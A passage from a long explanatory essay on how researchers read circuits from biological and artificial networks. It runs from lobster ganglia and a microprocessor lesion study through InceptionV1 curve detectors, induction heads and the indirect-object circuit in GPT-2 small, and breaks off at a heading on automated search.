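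Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of models was enough to settle how animals are built. A lobster could work with any of these circuits even if real lobsters differ much less from one another. Measurements from animals partly answer this objection. *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance* (Marder, 2018) reports two- to sixfold variation in many of the parameters important to the ganglion's dynamics. *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions* (Grashow, Brookings and Marder, 2010) concluded from experiments that synapses can make up for differences in the neurons themselves. The measured variation is large, but much smaller than the range over which synapses could vary in the 2004 model, so the simulation probably overstates how different healthy lobsters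 are.

Newer models have reproduced the finding that circuits with different parameters can produce similar output. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026), seven of the 15 parameters spanned more than 94% of their permitted range across a set of simulated circuits whose bursts had the same order and similar timing. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) started from 100 circuits with similar output and different parameters. Their rhythm withstood changes to the synapses better than changes to the neurons' own properties, and a wiring diagram does not include those properties.

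Circuits that behave alike in normal conditions can behave differently under stress. Marder describes crabs whose rhythms all survived large changes in their environment, such as temperature and acidity. When the changes became extreme, the rhythms broke down and the crabs' underlying differences emerged. Relay circuits that are equivalent in Shannon's sense can likewise behave differently when a contact sticks.

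### A radio and a microprocessor

Methods for studying the nervous system are hard to judge when nobody knows the right answer in advance. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), the cell biologist Lazebnik imagined his colleagues trying to repair a device that engineers already understand, an old transistor radio with about a hundred components. The biologists would know only that it was supposed to play music.

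His biologists obtain a large supply of working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. Somebody finds a wire without which the music stops, and names the long metal object at its other end the Most Important Component. A student in another laboratory finds a graphite object, the Really Important Component, that some radios need instead. The two camps argue until somebody discovers a switch that determines which of the objects the radio requires. (Anyone who knows old radios will recognise two aerials and the switch between wavebands.)

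These findings are all correct, and sometimes they are enough to repair the radio, for instance when a part has visibly burned out. But the radio also has tunable components, which look the same and have the same connections whether or not they are set properly. Lazebnik's own radio stayed broken, partly because somebody had lost its diagram. He thought that biology lacked a formal, quantitative language like the engineer's schematic.

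Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a chip whose wiring diagram was already known. The chip was the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, of the Atari games console. Another team had photographed the bare chip under a microscope and recovered the connections of its 3,510 transistors accurately enough to simulate the chip and run games on it. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three behaviours of one animal.

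For the lesion study, they disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each game could still start up and draw its first picture.

| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

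The chip's transistors make up small general-purpose parts, such as adders that sum two binary digits, and the games are programs that use those parts. A neuroscientist might wrongly conclude from the second row that the chip contains Donkey Kong transistors and Space Invaders transistors. A damaged part stops a game only if the instructions the game runs in its first moments depend on it. Which transistors seem specific to Donkey Kong therefore depends on which other games the experimenters tried, and Jonas and Kording doubted that such a result would carry over to new ones. They lesioned each transistor by forcing it to stay switched on, and forcing it off might have given a different list.

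The complete schematic did not prevent the mistake because the lesion study did not use it. The study links a transistor directly to a game and skips the levels between them. Engineers explain the processor level by level: transistors form logic gates, gates form adders, adders form part of an arithmetic unit, and the program's instructions determine what that unit does next. Jonas and Kording counted this kind of description as understanding, but none of their methods produced it.

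The other methods gave results that looked just as convincing. Some transistors were strongly tuned to the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen, although Jonas and Kording knew that the five they plotted had no direct role in setting it. An algorithm that sorts components by their connections found several types of transistor, although the chip has only one physical type. A few of these groups did have real functions, such as storing a value. The average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms much like those of a brain, but the chip's rhythms were by-products of its computation.

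They also tried Granger causality, a method for inferring that one signal influences another if the first signal's past helps predict the second's future. They correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds results. For Pitfall, they missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

The paper prompted some self-examination. Improbable Research's *How well scientists understand how to figure out how the brain works* (2016) reproduced part of an essay from the blog The Elusive Self, whose author had spent most of a weekend wondering what cognitive neuroscience was trying to achieve. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a brain differs from a microprocessor. Neurons are analogue, typically have hundreds or thousands of times as many inputs as a transistor, and evolved rather than being designed. Still, Jonas and Kording saw little reason to expect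 the methods to work better on a brain than on a simpler device whose every part can be inspected.

They also acknowledged that the lesions would have been much easier to interpret if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, such as one kind of sum. A theory that gave them reason to look for adders would also have helped. Their result is therefore evidence against applying these methods without a hypothesis to a behaviour that involves many operations at once, and less clearly against lesions or wiring diagrams themselves. *A dynamical perspective* (2024), a review of gene regulation, draws on the same study to recommend recording how a system changes over time and combining this with large numbers of deliberate perturbations.

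Research on the fly comes closer to the conditions Jonas and Kording wanted. Feeding and grooming are simple behaviours with known sensory neurons at one end and known output neurons at the other, and researchers can use the map to choose which neurons in between to test. The review *Connectomes* (2026) describes a hypothesis that came from the map itself. Researchers charted all the synapses onto the axons of 1,314 neurons that carry commands from the fly's brain down to its nerve cord. They found that a group of eight neurons running the other way contacts the giant fibres, which trigger the fly's escape. They predicted that this group would adjust the escape circuit, which earlier work on function had not suggested. Experiments then showed that stimulating the eight neurons makes the giant fibres more excitable.

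Jonas and Kording mentioned artificial neural networks as another man-made system that researchers were trying to reverse-engineer. They acknowledged some progress on networks that classify images, but called more complex systems "still completely opaque".

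## Circuits read from the weights, 2018–2022

In 2018, a year after Jonas and Kording published their study of the microprocessor, Chris Olah began trying to explain the neurons of artificial networks from their weights. Unlike neuroscientists, he could read off the exact strength of every connection. Much of the work that followed dealt with the image classifier InceptionV1. In the 2020 essay *Zoom In*, which grew out of this work, Olah and colleagues claimed that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks, even when the networks learn different tasks.

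Olah and colleagues called their claims speculative and modelled the list on Theodor Schwann's cell theory of 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's three claims, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought a bold claim was worth stating clearly even at that risk. Their weakest claim, universality, was that similar features and circuits form in different networks. The evidence was anecdotal, such as the curve detectors they had seen in four well-known image classifiers. If universality holds, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features; otherwise, they would have to study each important network from scratch.

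A circuit in this sense is a subgraph whose edges have the network's own weights. If the nodes are directions u and v rather than single neurons, the weight between them is u W vᵀ, where W is the matrix of weights between the layers. Olah and colleagues argued that an explanation of such a circuit can be tested rigorously, because anyone who understands the circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing a weight. But each explanation covers only a tiny part of what the network does.

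### The curve detectors

The main test case was a family of ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1. Each seemed to detect curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels in one orientation. Researchers disagreed at the time about whether neurons track meaningful properties of images. *Curve Detectors* described curves as a good place to make progress on this question because most people accepted that networks learn edge detectors, a curve is only a modest step beyond an edge, and artificial curves are easy to generate.

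Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that the neurons really detect curves. Four of them concern what makes the neurons respond:

- When an algorithm adjusts an image to raise a neuron's activation as far as possible, the result contains curves. Everything in that image is there because it raised the activation, so this is causal evidence.
- The photographs that activate a neuron most strongly contain curves in the expected orientation. Photographs that activate it moderately tend to contain less perfect curves, or curves at a slightly different angle.
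- Artificial curves activate the neurons only near the expected orientation, and straight lines and sharp corners do not activate them strongly.
- As one rotates a photograph, the neuron for one orientation gradually stops responding and its neighbour in the family starts.

The other three arguments are based on the connections between neurons. The weights leading into the neurons amount to a method for detecting curves. These neurons feed others that respond to things containing curves, such as circles and spirals. When the researchers used the same method to set a new network's weights by hand, its neurons behaved much like the originals.

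Several of the tests of what the neurons respond to come from visual neuroscience, and the neuroscientist Brian Wandell had pressed the team in 2019 about not using tuning curves. Olah and colleagues thought that their arguments together met the standards of that field, though they couldn't rule out that some other, rare stimulus also activates the neurons. The arguments from connections matter most here because tuning alone would not have been enough. Jonas and Kording had found transistors that were strongly tuned to a pixel's brightness but did nothing to set it.

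InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same neuron at every position in the image. The connection between two kinds of neuron is therefore a small grid of weights, here 5 by 5, with one weight for each relative position. The curve detectors get much of their input from cruder curve detectors in an earlier layer. Between an early detector and a later one with the same orientation, the positive weights lie along the curve, and the weights around them are negative or close to zero.

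Suppose, for example, that five positions along the curve have a weight of 1 and the other 20 have a weight of −0.2. If the early detector has an activation of 1 at only those five positions, the later neuron receives 5. If the early detector is active everywhere, as it might be on a busy texture, the later neuron receives only 5 − 4 = 1. So the later neuron responds when a small piece of curve lies at every point along a larger curve, and responds much less to curviness in general. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the curve, which makes the later neuron even more selective. The pattern of weights rotates with the orientation of the later neuron, a symmetry that Olah and colleagues call equivariance.

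Olah and colleagues calculated these grids by multiplying the weights of two successive steps in this part of InceptionV1, ignoring the ReLU between them. The first step reduces the number of channels, and the second applies the 5 by 5 grid. The product is correct only where the ReLU lets the signal through, as the worked neuron at the beginning showed. They also acknowledged many smaller weights whose role they didn't understand.

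*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) described the hand-written version in full. According to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, one author set the weights without looking at the original network, and the result had around 50,000 parameters. Its first layer contains Gabor filters, each of which responds to edges and stripes at one angle. These feed rough line detectors, which feed better line detectors and early curve detectors, which feed the curve detectors. At each stage, a shape gets positive weights from simpler shapes that lie along its tangent. The circuits for different orientations are rotated copies of each other, which shortens the description about 50-fold by Shah's estimate.

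When Cammarata and colleagues tested both networks on artificial curves, the hand-written neurons approximated the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations, but did not handle changes in colour and texture as the natural ones do. The test shows that the method the researchers described is enough to detect clean curves. The test alone does not show that InceptionV1 uses that method, since different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, as Shannon's two relay circuits do with different contacts. Checking that requires examining the original weights. The hand-written neurons' difficulty with colour and texture suggests that some of the weights left out of the explanation are useful.

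Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, found curve detectors beyond the ten neurons by applying sparse autoencoders to the same network. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to re-express a layer's activations as a small number of active features out of a large set. The additional detectors fill gaps between those that correspond to single neurons.

*Zoom In* includes a feature that nobody had predicted, in case readers suspect that researchers who look for curves will find curves. Some neurons respond to fine detail on one side of their field of view and coarse patterns on the other. These confused Olah and colleagues at first, but they then realised that the neurons help to find the boundary of an object in front of a blurred background.

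### Dog heads and cars

A larger circuit, spanning four layers, recognises dog heads. For three layers, the network keeps two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other at each step. Both then excite a final set of neurons that respond whichever way the dog faces. Hubel and Wiesel had suggested a similar arrangement for complex cells in cats.

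Because the two pathways inhibit each other, the circuit acts somewhat like an "exclusive or", according to Olah and colleagues. In a simplified version, let L and R be the evidence for the left and right directions, each either 0 or 1. The left pathway outputs ReLU(L − R), the right pathway outputs ReLU(R − L), and the last neuron adds the two. The sum is 1 when there is evidence for only one direction and 0 when there is evidence for both, whereas a plain "or" would output 1 in both cases.

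The researchers were surprised to find so much structure, because a network could detect dogs more crudely from eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. The weights show that the arrangement matters. For example, a neuron for a head with a neck takes input from head detectors only on the side where the head should be. When the researchers removed the neuron for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right. This lesion is more informative than those of Jonas and Kording, because the researchers knew from the weights which failure to expect. The circuit as described is still incomplete, since parts of a head also influence the last neurons through more direct routes outside both pathways.

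In the car circuit, a neuron in a middle layer detects cars by combining windows at the top of its field of view with wheels at the bottom. The next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, and has no neuron for cars alone. Olah and colleagues concluded that these polysemantic neurons are in a sense deliberate, since the network had separated cars from everything else before mixing them with dogs. They suggested that this feature superposition saves neurons and works as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together.

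Two neurons could store three features. Suppose a left-facing dog gives them activations of (1, 0), a right-facing dog (0, 1) and a car (1, 1). In the next layer, a neuron with weights 1 and −1 responds only to the left-facing dog, because the two contributions cancel on a car. A neuron with weights 1 and 1 and a constant of −1 responds only to the car. But if both dogs appear in one picture, the activations add up to (1, 1), and the next layer cannot distinguish them from a car.

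The example also shows why nobody can interpret the weights of polysemantic neurons one at a time. The first neuron is active for cars and has a weight of +1 to the dog detector, but cars don't excite the dog detector because the second neuron cancels the effect. If two polysemantic neurons have five meanings each, changing the weight between them to suit one of the 25 pairs of meanings also alters the other 24. Gorton's autoencoders made some progress with this problem too, splitting some polysemantic neurons into features with fewer meanings.

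### Motifs, from genes to chips

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues draw comparisons with cells, microscopes and neuroscience, but never with electronics, despite the word "circuit". The closest they come to electronics is a remark that some circuits implement AND, OR or XOR. They call a pattern that recurs in many circuits a "circuit motif", a term from systems biology, which studies how the parts of a cell work together as a network. Cammarata made the connection to that field, and the essay cites a textbook by the biologist Uri Alon. The motifs in *Zoom In* include equivariance, superposition and the dog circuit's method of detecting two cases separately before combining them.

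Researchers in Alon's field had already made the comparison with electronics. *Network motifs in the transcriptional regulation network of Escherichia coli* (Shen-Orr, Milo and colleagues, 2002) set out to break the "complex wiring diagrams" of gene regulation into basic building blocks. Later that year, Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues applied the same idea to genes, neurons, food webs, web pages and electronic chips in *Network Motifs* (2002). They counted every pattern of three or four connected nodes in each network. Then they shuffled the connections at random, keeping each node's number of incoming and outgoing connections, and counted again. A pattern is a motif if it appears significantly more often in the real network than in the shuffled ones.

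One motif, the feedforward loop, has three nodes. X connects to Y, and both X and Y connect to Z.

| Network | Feedforward loops | Average in shuffled versions |
|---|---|---|
| Genes of the bacterium *E. coli* | 40 | 7 ± 3 |
| Genes of yeast | 70 | 11 ± 4 |
| Neurons of the worm *C. elegans* | 125 | 90 ± 10 |
| A forward-logic chip (s15850) | 424 | 2 ± 2 |

Milo and colleagues suggest that the loop may filter out brief signals. If Z needs input from both X and Y, and Y takes time to respond, then a short pulse from X ends before Y responds, and Z stays off. A lasting signal turns Z on, and Z switches off promptly when X does. This would be useful for both a gene and a sensory neuron in a noisy environment.

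However, the worm's excess of feedforward loops is much smaller than the chip's, and the likeness is to one type of chip, not to electronics as a whole. Digital fractional multipliers, another type of circuit, had loops in which X drives Y, Y drives Z and Z drives X. The largest multiplier had 40 of these loops, while its shuffled versions averaged 1. Milo and colleagues concluded that motifs depend on what a network is for. Food webs, which carry energy rather than information, had fewer feedforward loops than expected by chance.

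The motifs in *Zoom In* rest on weaker evidence than Milo's, since Olah and colleagues noticed them by eye and did not compare them with random networks. They could hardly have used Milo's method unchanged. Before training starts, engineers decide which neurons can connect, so counting connection patterns would only recover their design. Training sets the signs and sizes of the weights, which Milo's counts leave out.

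### Virtual weights

Attention heads have no counterpart in InceptionV1, so language models needed new methods. In December 2021, Elhage and colleagues supplied some. They likened the task to recovering a program's source code, and they began with very small programs: transformers with at most two layers and no MLP layers at all. (GPT-3, a large model of the time, had 96 layers.)

In *Zoom In*, an edge joins only neurons in adjacent layers. In a transformer, whatever a part writes to the residual stream stays there unless a later part cancels it, so layer 2 can affect layer 20 directly. Elhage and colleagues describe such a connection with a virtual weight, the product of the weights one part uses to write and the weights the other uses to read.

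In a stream with only two numbers, a neuron in an early layer might have the output vector (1, 2), and a neuron in a later layer might read the stream with the weights (3, −1). When the first neuron's activation is 1, it adds 1 to the first number and 2 to the second, which changes the later neuron's total by 3 × 1 + (−1) × 2 = 1. The two neurons therefore behave as though a weight of 1 connected them directly, however many layers lie between them. If the later neuron read with (2, −1) instead, the virtual weight would be 2 × 1 + (−1) × 2 = 0, and the first neuron would have no direct effect on the later one, even though both use both numbers.

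Virtual weights have an advantage over the numbers in the stream, which have no fixed meaning. If one swapped the stream's two numbers throughout the model, the writer would have (2, 1) and the reader (−1, 3), but the virtual weight would still be −2 + 3 = 1, and the model would behave exactly as before. Elhage and colleagues point out that the same holds for any rotation of the stream, as long as one rotates all the matrices that interact with it.

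A virtual weight describes only the direct connection between two neurons. If a neuron in between detects what the first one wrote and adds (−1, −2) to the stream, the later neuron receives 0 in total, although its virtual weight from the first neuron is still 1. Elhage and colleagues found hints that this happens, as some neurons write roughly the opposite of what they read, perhaps to clear space in a crowded stream. In large models, many virtual weights are also only interference between features that share the stream.

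### Expanding a transformer into paths

The same multiplication works for a whole model. Without any layers, a transformer would multiply each token's vector by the final matrix U, and the best it could do is learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". With one layer of attention heads, the logits at position i are

logits = tᵢ U + Σ aᵢⱼ (tⱼ W U), summed over all heads and all positions j up to i

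where tⱼ is the vector of the token at position j, and aᵢⱼ and W are a head's attention weights and matrix, as before. The first term is the direct path from the current token to the output. Each of the others is a path from some token through one head.

Two layers with one head each give four paths, one for each term in (1 + h₁)(1 + h₂) = 1 + h₁ + h₂ + h₁h₂. The signal can skip both heads, pass through either one, or pass through both. The contributions of the paths add up to the total, as in a signal-flow graph without loops. With 12 heads in every layer, the number of paths grows from 13² = 169 for two layers to about 138 billion for ten.

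Elhage and colleagues could ignore most of the paths in their two-layer model. They ran the model repeatedly with its attention weights fixed and found that leaving out the paths that carry information through two heads in a row made its predictions only slightly worse. They speculated that such paths matter more in larger models.

Elhage and colleagues describe fixing the attention weights as running the model twice, once to record them and once to use the recorded values. That leaves the question of how a head arrives at its attention weights. The head computes a score for each earlier position j,

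score = xᵢ M xⱼᵀ

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the vectors in the stream at the two positions and M is another learned matrix. A softmax then turns the scores into attention weights. Engineers usually describe the calculation in terms of a query from position i, a key from position j, and a value that the head carries back and outputs. M combines the query and key matrices, so Elhage and colleagues call this half of the head its QK circuit. W combines the output and value matrices and forms the OV circuit. The QK circuit determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit determines what it copies from there.

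In a one-layer model, the split predicts specific mistakes. Suppose a head helps complete "keep … in mind". At the word "in", its QK circuit gives a high score to the earlier "keep", and its OV circuit then raises the logit for "mind". If the same head also completes "keep … at bay", its OV circuit must raise the logit for "bay" whenever the head attends to "keep". The head therefore also raises "bay" after "keep … in" and "mind" after "keep … at". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors.

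Elhage and colleagues could write out each half of an attention head as a table with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. With about 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries. They compared understanding the one-layer model to understanding a large database. How the model works is fully understood, but it contains too much for anyone to keep in mind at once.

### The induction circuit

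The two-layer model contained something more like an algorithm, carried out by heads that Elhage and colleagues named induction heads. These heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next. In the text "Mrs Dursley saw Mrs", an induction head predicts "Dursley".

A head in the first layer can't do this. To find the right place, it would have to recognise "Dursley" as the word that came after "Mrs", but its key at that position depends only on "Dursley" itself and its position. The circuit solves the problem with two heads. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends one position back and copies what it finds, so that the stream at "Dursley" now also contains the information that "Mrs" came before. In the second layer, the induction head's query comes from the current token, "Mrs", and its keys come from this information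 about preceding tokens. Treating each word as one token and using invented scores, the second head computes the following:

| Position | Token | Information from the previous-token head | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mrs | none | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | Dursley | "Mrs" came before | 5 | 0.98 |
| 3 | saw | "Dursley" came before | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | Mrs (current) | "saw" came before | 0 | 0.007 |

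The head puts nearly all its attention on "Dursley". Its OV circuit then raises the logit of the token it attends to, and the model predicts "Dursley". If the current token hasn't appeared before, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and does almost nothing. None of this requires the model to have learned that "Dursley" often follows "Mrs".

Elhage and colleagues checked the account in two ways. First, they gave the model a repeated sequence of random tokens, so that it could not rely on which words usually go together, and the heads still attended to the right places. Second, they examined the eigenvalues of the heads' matrices. A matrix that copies should preserve the direction of many of its inputs, which produces positive eigenvalues, whereas a random matrix has as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. The induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues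 for both matching and copying tokens. This is good evidence but not proof, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some of the tokens it should copy.

The model was also more complicated than it first appeared. After publication, the team found an error in the code that produced a diagram of which heads feed into which others. In the corrected diagram, the previous-token head is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

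Elhage and colleagues warn that methods that measure influence by a slope could give misleading results for the circuit. In the table, a small change in the matching score hardly affects the attention weight, because the softmax is close to its maximum. The slope is about 0.02 per unit of score, so a linear estimate predicts that removing the whole score of 5 would lower the attention weight by about 0.1. The weight would actually fall from 0.98 to 0.25, an even split among the four positions. A method that relied on the slope would therefore attribute little of the prediction to the first "Mrs", although the circuit can't work without it. The diode's linear model also failed because the change was large and moved away from the operating point.

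The bigger gap was the MLP layers, which hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Their nonlinearity blocks the expansion into paths, and Elhage and colleagues had little success finding neurons they could interpret. The researchers could therefore hope to explain only the parts of a large model where attention heads work mostly without the MLP layers.

### Induction heads in larger models

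Language models predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones because they have more context to draw on. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) call this in-context learning, and in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* they suggest that induction heads account for most of it in models of every size. They also suggest that in large models these heads match tokens that are only similar to the current one, which would let them continue a pattern as well as repeat a phrase.

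Induction circuits are hard to read from the weights of a large model with MLP layers, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raise the logit of that attended token. Heads that meet this definition are easy to find, but they may not use the same circuit as those in the two-layer model.

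"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) measured in-context learning by comparing a model's loss at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text, throughout the training of dozens of models. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token. In models with more than one layer, the difference in loss jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A difference of 0.4 means that the correct token is typically about 1.5 times as probable at the later position. Induction heads formed in the same short period. One-layer models, which can't form them, never acquired much in-context learning.

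The change is also visible in individual predictions. On the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter novel, models became much better during this period at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times. They became worse at the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", as an induction head would, because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

Timing alone could be a coincidence of a deeper kind. Perhaps the models learn at that point to combine layers in general, which then makes induction heads and several other mechanisms possible at once. Olsson and colleagues therefore altered the architecture so that a single layer was enough for induction. Each head in the altered models used the key

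s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁

at position j, where kⱼ is the ordinary key and s is a learned number between 0 and 1. This mixes in information about the previous token, which otherwise takes an extra head. One-layer models now acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than usual. Since a one-layer model has no layers to combine, the result counts against the rival explanation, at least for small models. It doesn't show that large models have no other mechanism.

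The most direct evidence comes from ablation. When Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads from small models without MLP layers, almost all in-context learning disappeared. Removing the heads from small models with MLP layers also clearly reduced in-context learning, but they were less certain that the heads account for most of it, because the MLP layers may contribute through their interactions with attention. They had no ablations for their largest models. The evidence for those models is mainly correlational and comes from as few as 15 snapshots of each model during training, so it is less surprising that two changes coincide.

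Even if induction heads cause the sudden improvement, they may not account for most in-context learning in the finished model. The difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens stays near 0.4 for the rest of training, while the model gets better at predicting both. Olsson and colleagues note that reducing loss by the same amount is probably harder when the loss starts lower, and may require mechanisms that form later.

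## Circuits found by intervention, 2022–2024

Olsson and colleagues had to identify induction heads in large models by their behaviour, because the weights were too hard to read. Other researchers soon defined whole circuits by experiment. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) treat a model as a graph of components, such as attention heads, and define a circuit as any subgraph responsible for some behaviour. They acknowledge that this is coarser than the definition in *Zoom In*, where the nodes are features. They test a proposed circuit by ablating everything outside it, which doesn't require interpreting the weights.

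The study used GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads. It was orders of magnitude smaller than the leading models of 2022.

### Patching one prompt into another

Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small usually predicts "Mary". Wang and colleagues measured this with the logit difference, the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Across 100,000 prompts of this kind, the average difference was 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

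Activation patching tests which heads produce this result. It needs a second prompt with the same grammar but no correct answer, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". The researcher runs the model on the Alice prompt and records every head's output, then runs it on the Mary prompt with one head's output replaced by the recorded one. If the logit difference falls from 3.5 to 2.5, for example, that head's information about the names contributed 1 to the difference. The head's information about grammar is the same in both prompts, so it doesn't affect the measurement. This is resampling ablation with a carefully chosen second prompt.

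One can also run the Alice prompt and restore a single head's output from the Mary prompt. Restoring a head and removing it can give different results, just as stimulating a neuron and silencing it can. If the behaviour depends on both of two heads, removing either one destroys it, but restoring only one does not bring it back.

Activation patching affects everything after the head, so it mixes the head's direct effect with its effects through other heads. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, replaces the head's output only along chosen paths. To measure a head's direct effect on the logits, they passed the head's output from the Alice prompt towards the final matrix, kept every other head's output from the Mary prompt, and let the MLP layers along the way respond. In the signal-flow graph where x reached z both directly and through y, patching x would measure the total gain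 of 5, while patching only the direct path would measure −1.

### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits. At each step, they used path patching to find the heads that directly influenced the ones they had already found.

Three heads near the end of the model, which Wang and colleagues called name movers, strongly raised the logit difference and put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the correct name. To check that the heads copy whatever name they attend to, Wang and colleagues multiplied the stream at each name's position by the head's OV matrix and then by the final matrix. The name's logit was among the five highest more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

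The next step was to explain why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". Four earlier heads influence the name movers' queries. They attend to the second "John" and pass on two signals, the name and the position where it first appeared. Both make the name movers attend less to "John", and the position has the larger effect. Wang and colleagues called the four heads S-inhibition heads because "John" is the subject (S) of the last clause.

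These four heads get the position from still earlier heads that detect the repetition. Replacing those earlier heads' outputs with ones that carried altered position information lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect.

The algorithm that Wang and colleagues attribute to the model is to find all the names, discard any that appears twice, and output the one that remains. They sorted the heads into seven classes:

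| Class | Attends from | Attends to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | "went" | First "John" | Record at "went" that "John" came before |
| Induction heads | Second "John" | "went" | Signal the repetition and the first "John"'s position |
| Duplicate-token heads | Second "John" | First "John" | Send the same signal without using induction |
| S-inhibition heads | Final word | Second "John" | Turn the name movers away from "John" |
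| Name movers | Final word | "Mary" | Raise the logit for "Mary" |
| Negative name movers | Final word | "Mary" | Lower the logit for "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | Final word | Varies | Replace the name movers if those are missing |

Here the induction heads supply a position, whereas in earlier work they predicted the next token. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the heads supply this position. They suggested that the negative name movers keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

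The circuit contains 26 attention heads and uses 1.1% of the possible pairs of head and token position. It does not cover what the MLP layers do. The model could still do the task after the removal of any single MLP layer other than the first, but not after the removal of all the MLP layers that follow the first.

If the model avoids repeated names, as this account holds, repeating "Mary" should make it wrongly choose "John" more often. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses. The model then ranked "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence mentioned "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%. They conceded that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

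### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit in three ways. They ablated a head by replacing its output with its average output over prompts with three unrelated names. F(C) is the average logit difference when they ablate every head outside the circuit C, and F(M) is the same average for the whole model.

The circuit counts as faithful if its score, F(C), is close to the full model's score, F(M). The model scored 3.56 and the circuit scored 0.46 lower, or 87% of the model's score.

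Their test of completeness looks for parts that the circuit has missed. Suppose a model contains two identical mechanisms, and either is enough for the task. A circuit with only one of them would be perfectly faithful but incomplete. Removing that mechanism from both the circuit and the model would expose the omission, because the circuit would fail and the model would still succeed. Completeness therefore requires

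|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

to be small for every set K of heads in the circuit. There are too many sets to try them all. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small values, but a search that chose heads one at a time to make the value as large as possible reached 3.09. The circuit and the model can therefore behave very differently after the same damage, even though they score similarly when both are intact.

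Minimality requires that removing any head from the circuit changes the circuit's score, at least when some set of other heads has already been removed. Every head passed, though for some the change was only about 1% of the model's original score.

Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit that left out the backup and negative name movers, among other heads. Its score differed from the model's by only 0.1, so it was more faithful than the full circuit, but removing whole classes of heads showed that it was incomplete. The search for the worst set of heads to remove, however, found equally large failures in both circuits.

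### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues were surprised to find backup heads when they removed all three name movers at once to check that they had not missed any. The logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had taken over. They added the eight most influential replacements to the circuit. Before the removal, four of these had behaved much like name movers. The other four had behaved differently; for example, two attended equally to both names, and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model learned to compensate because it was trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network at each training step.

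Compensation makes ablation hard to interpret. Suppose the name movers contribute 3 to the logit difference, and the backup heads add 2.8 when the name movers are ablated. The ablation then lowers the difference by only 0.2, and a researcher relying on this test would conclude that the name movers hardly matter. Path patching from the name movers to the logits would measure the full 3, because it keeps the backup heads from reacting. Both measurements are correct, but they differ in what the experimenter holds fixed, as with the branches of Mason's amplifier.

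### Causal scrubbing

Researchers can identify the right heads in a circuit and still be wrong about what those heads do. Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests both. Researchers first specify which parts matter and what information each part carries. They then replace each part's activation with its activation on another prompt where, according to their hypothesis, that information is the same. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform as well as before.

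For example, if duplicate-token heads convey only the position of the first "John", their output on a sentence with "Bob" in the same two places should work just as well. Wang and colleagues ran this kind of test on one part of their circuit when they changed the names.

Full causal scrubbing treats every path from the input to the output separately. This is often impractical because there are so many paths, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) note in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. GPT-2 small has about 23 trillion paths through its attention heads alone.

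### Automated search

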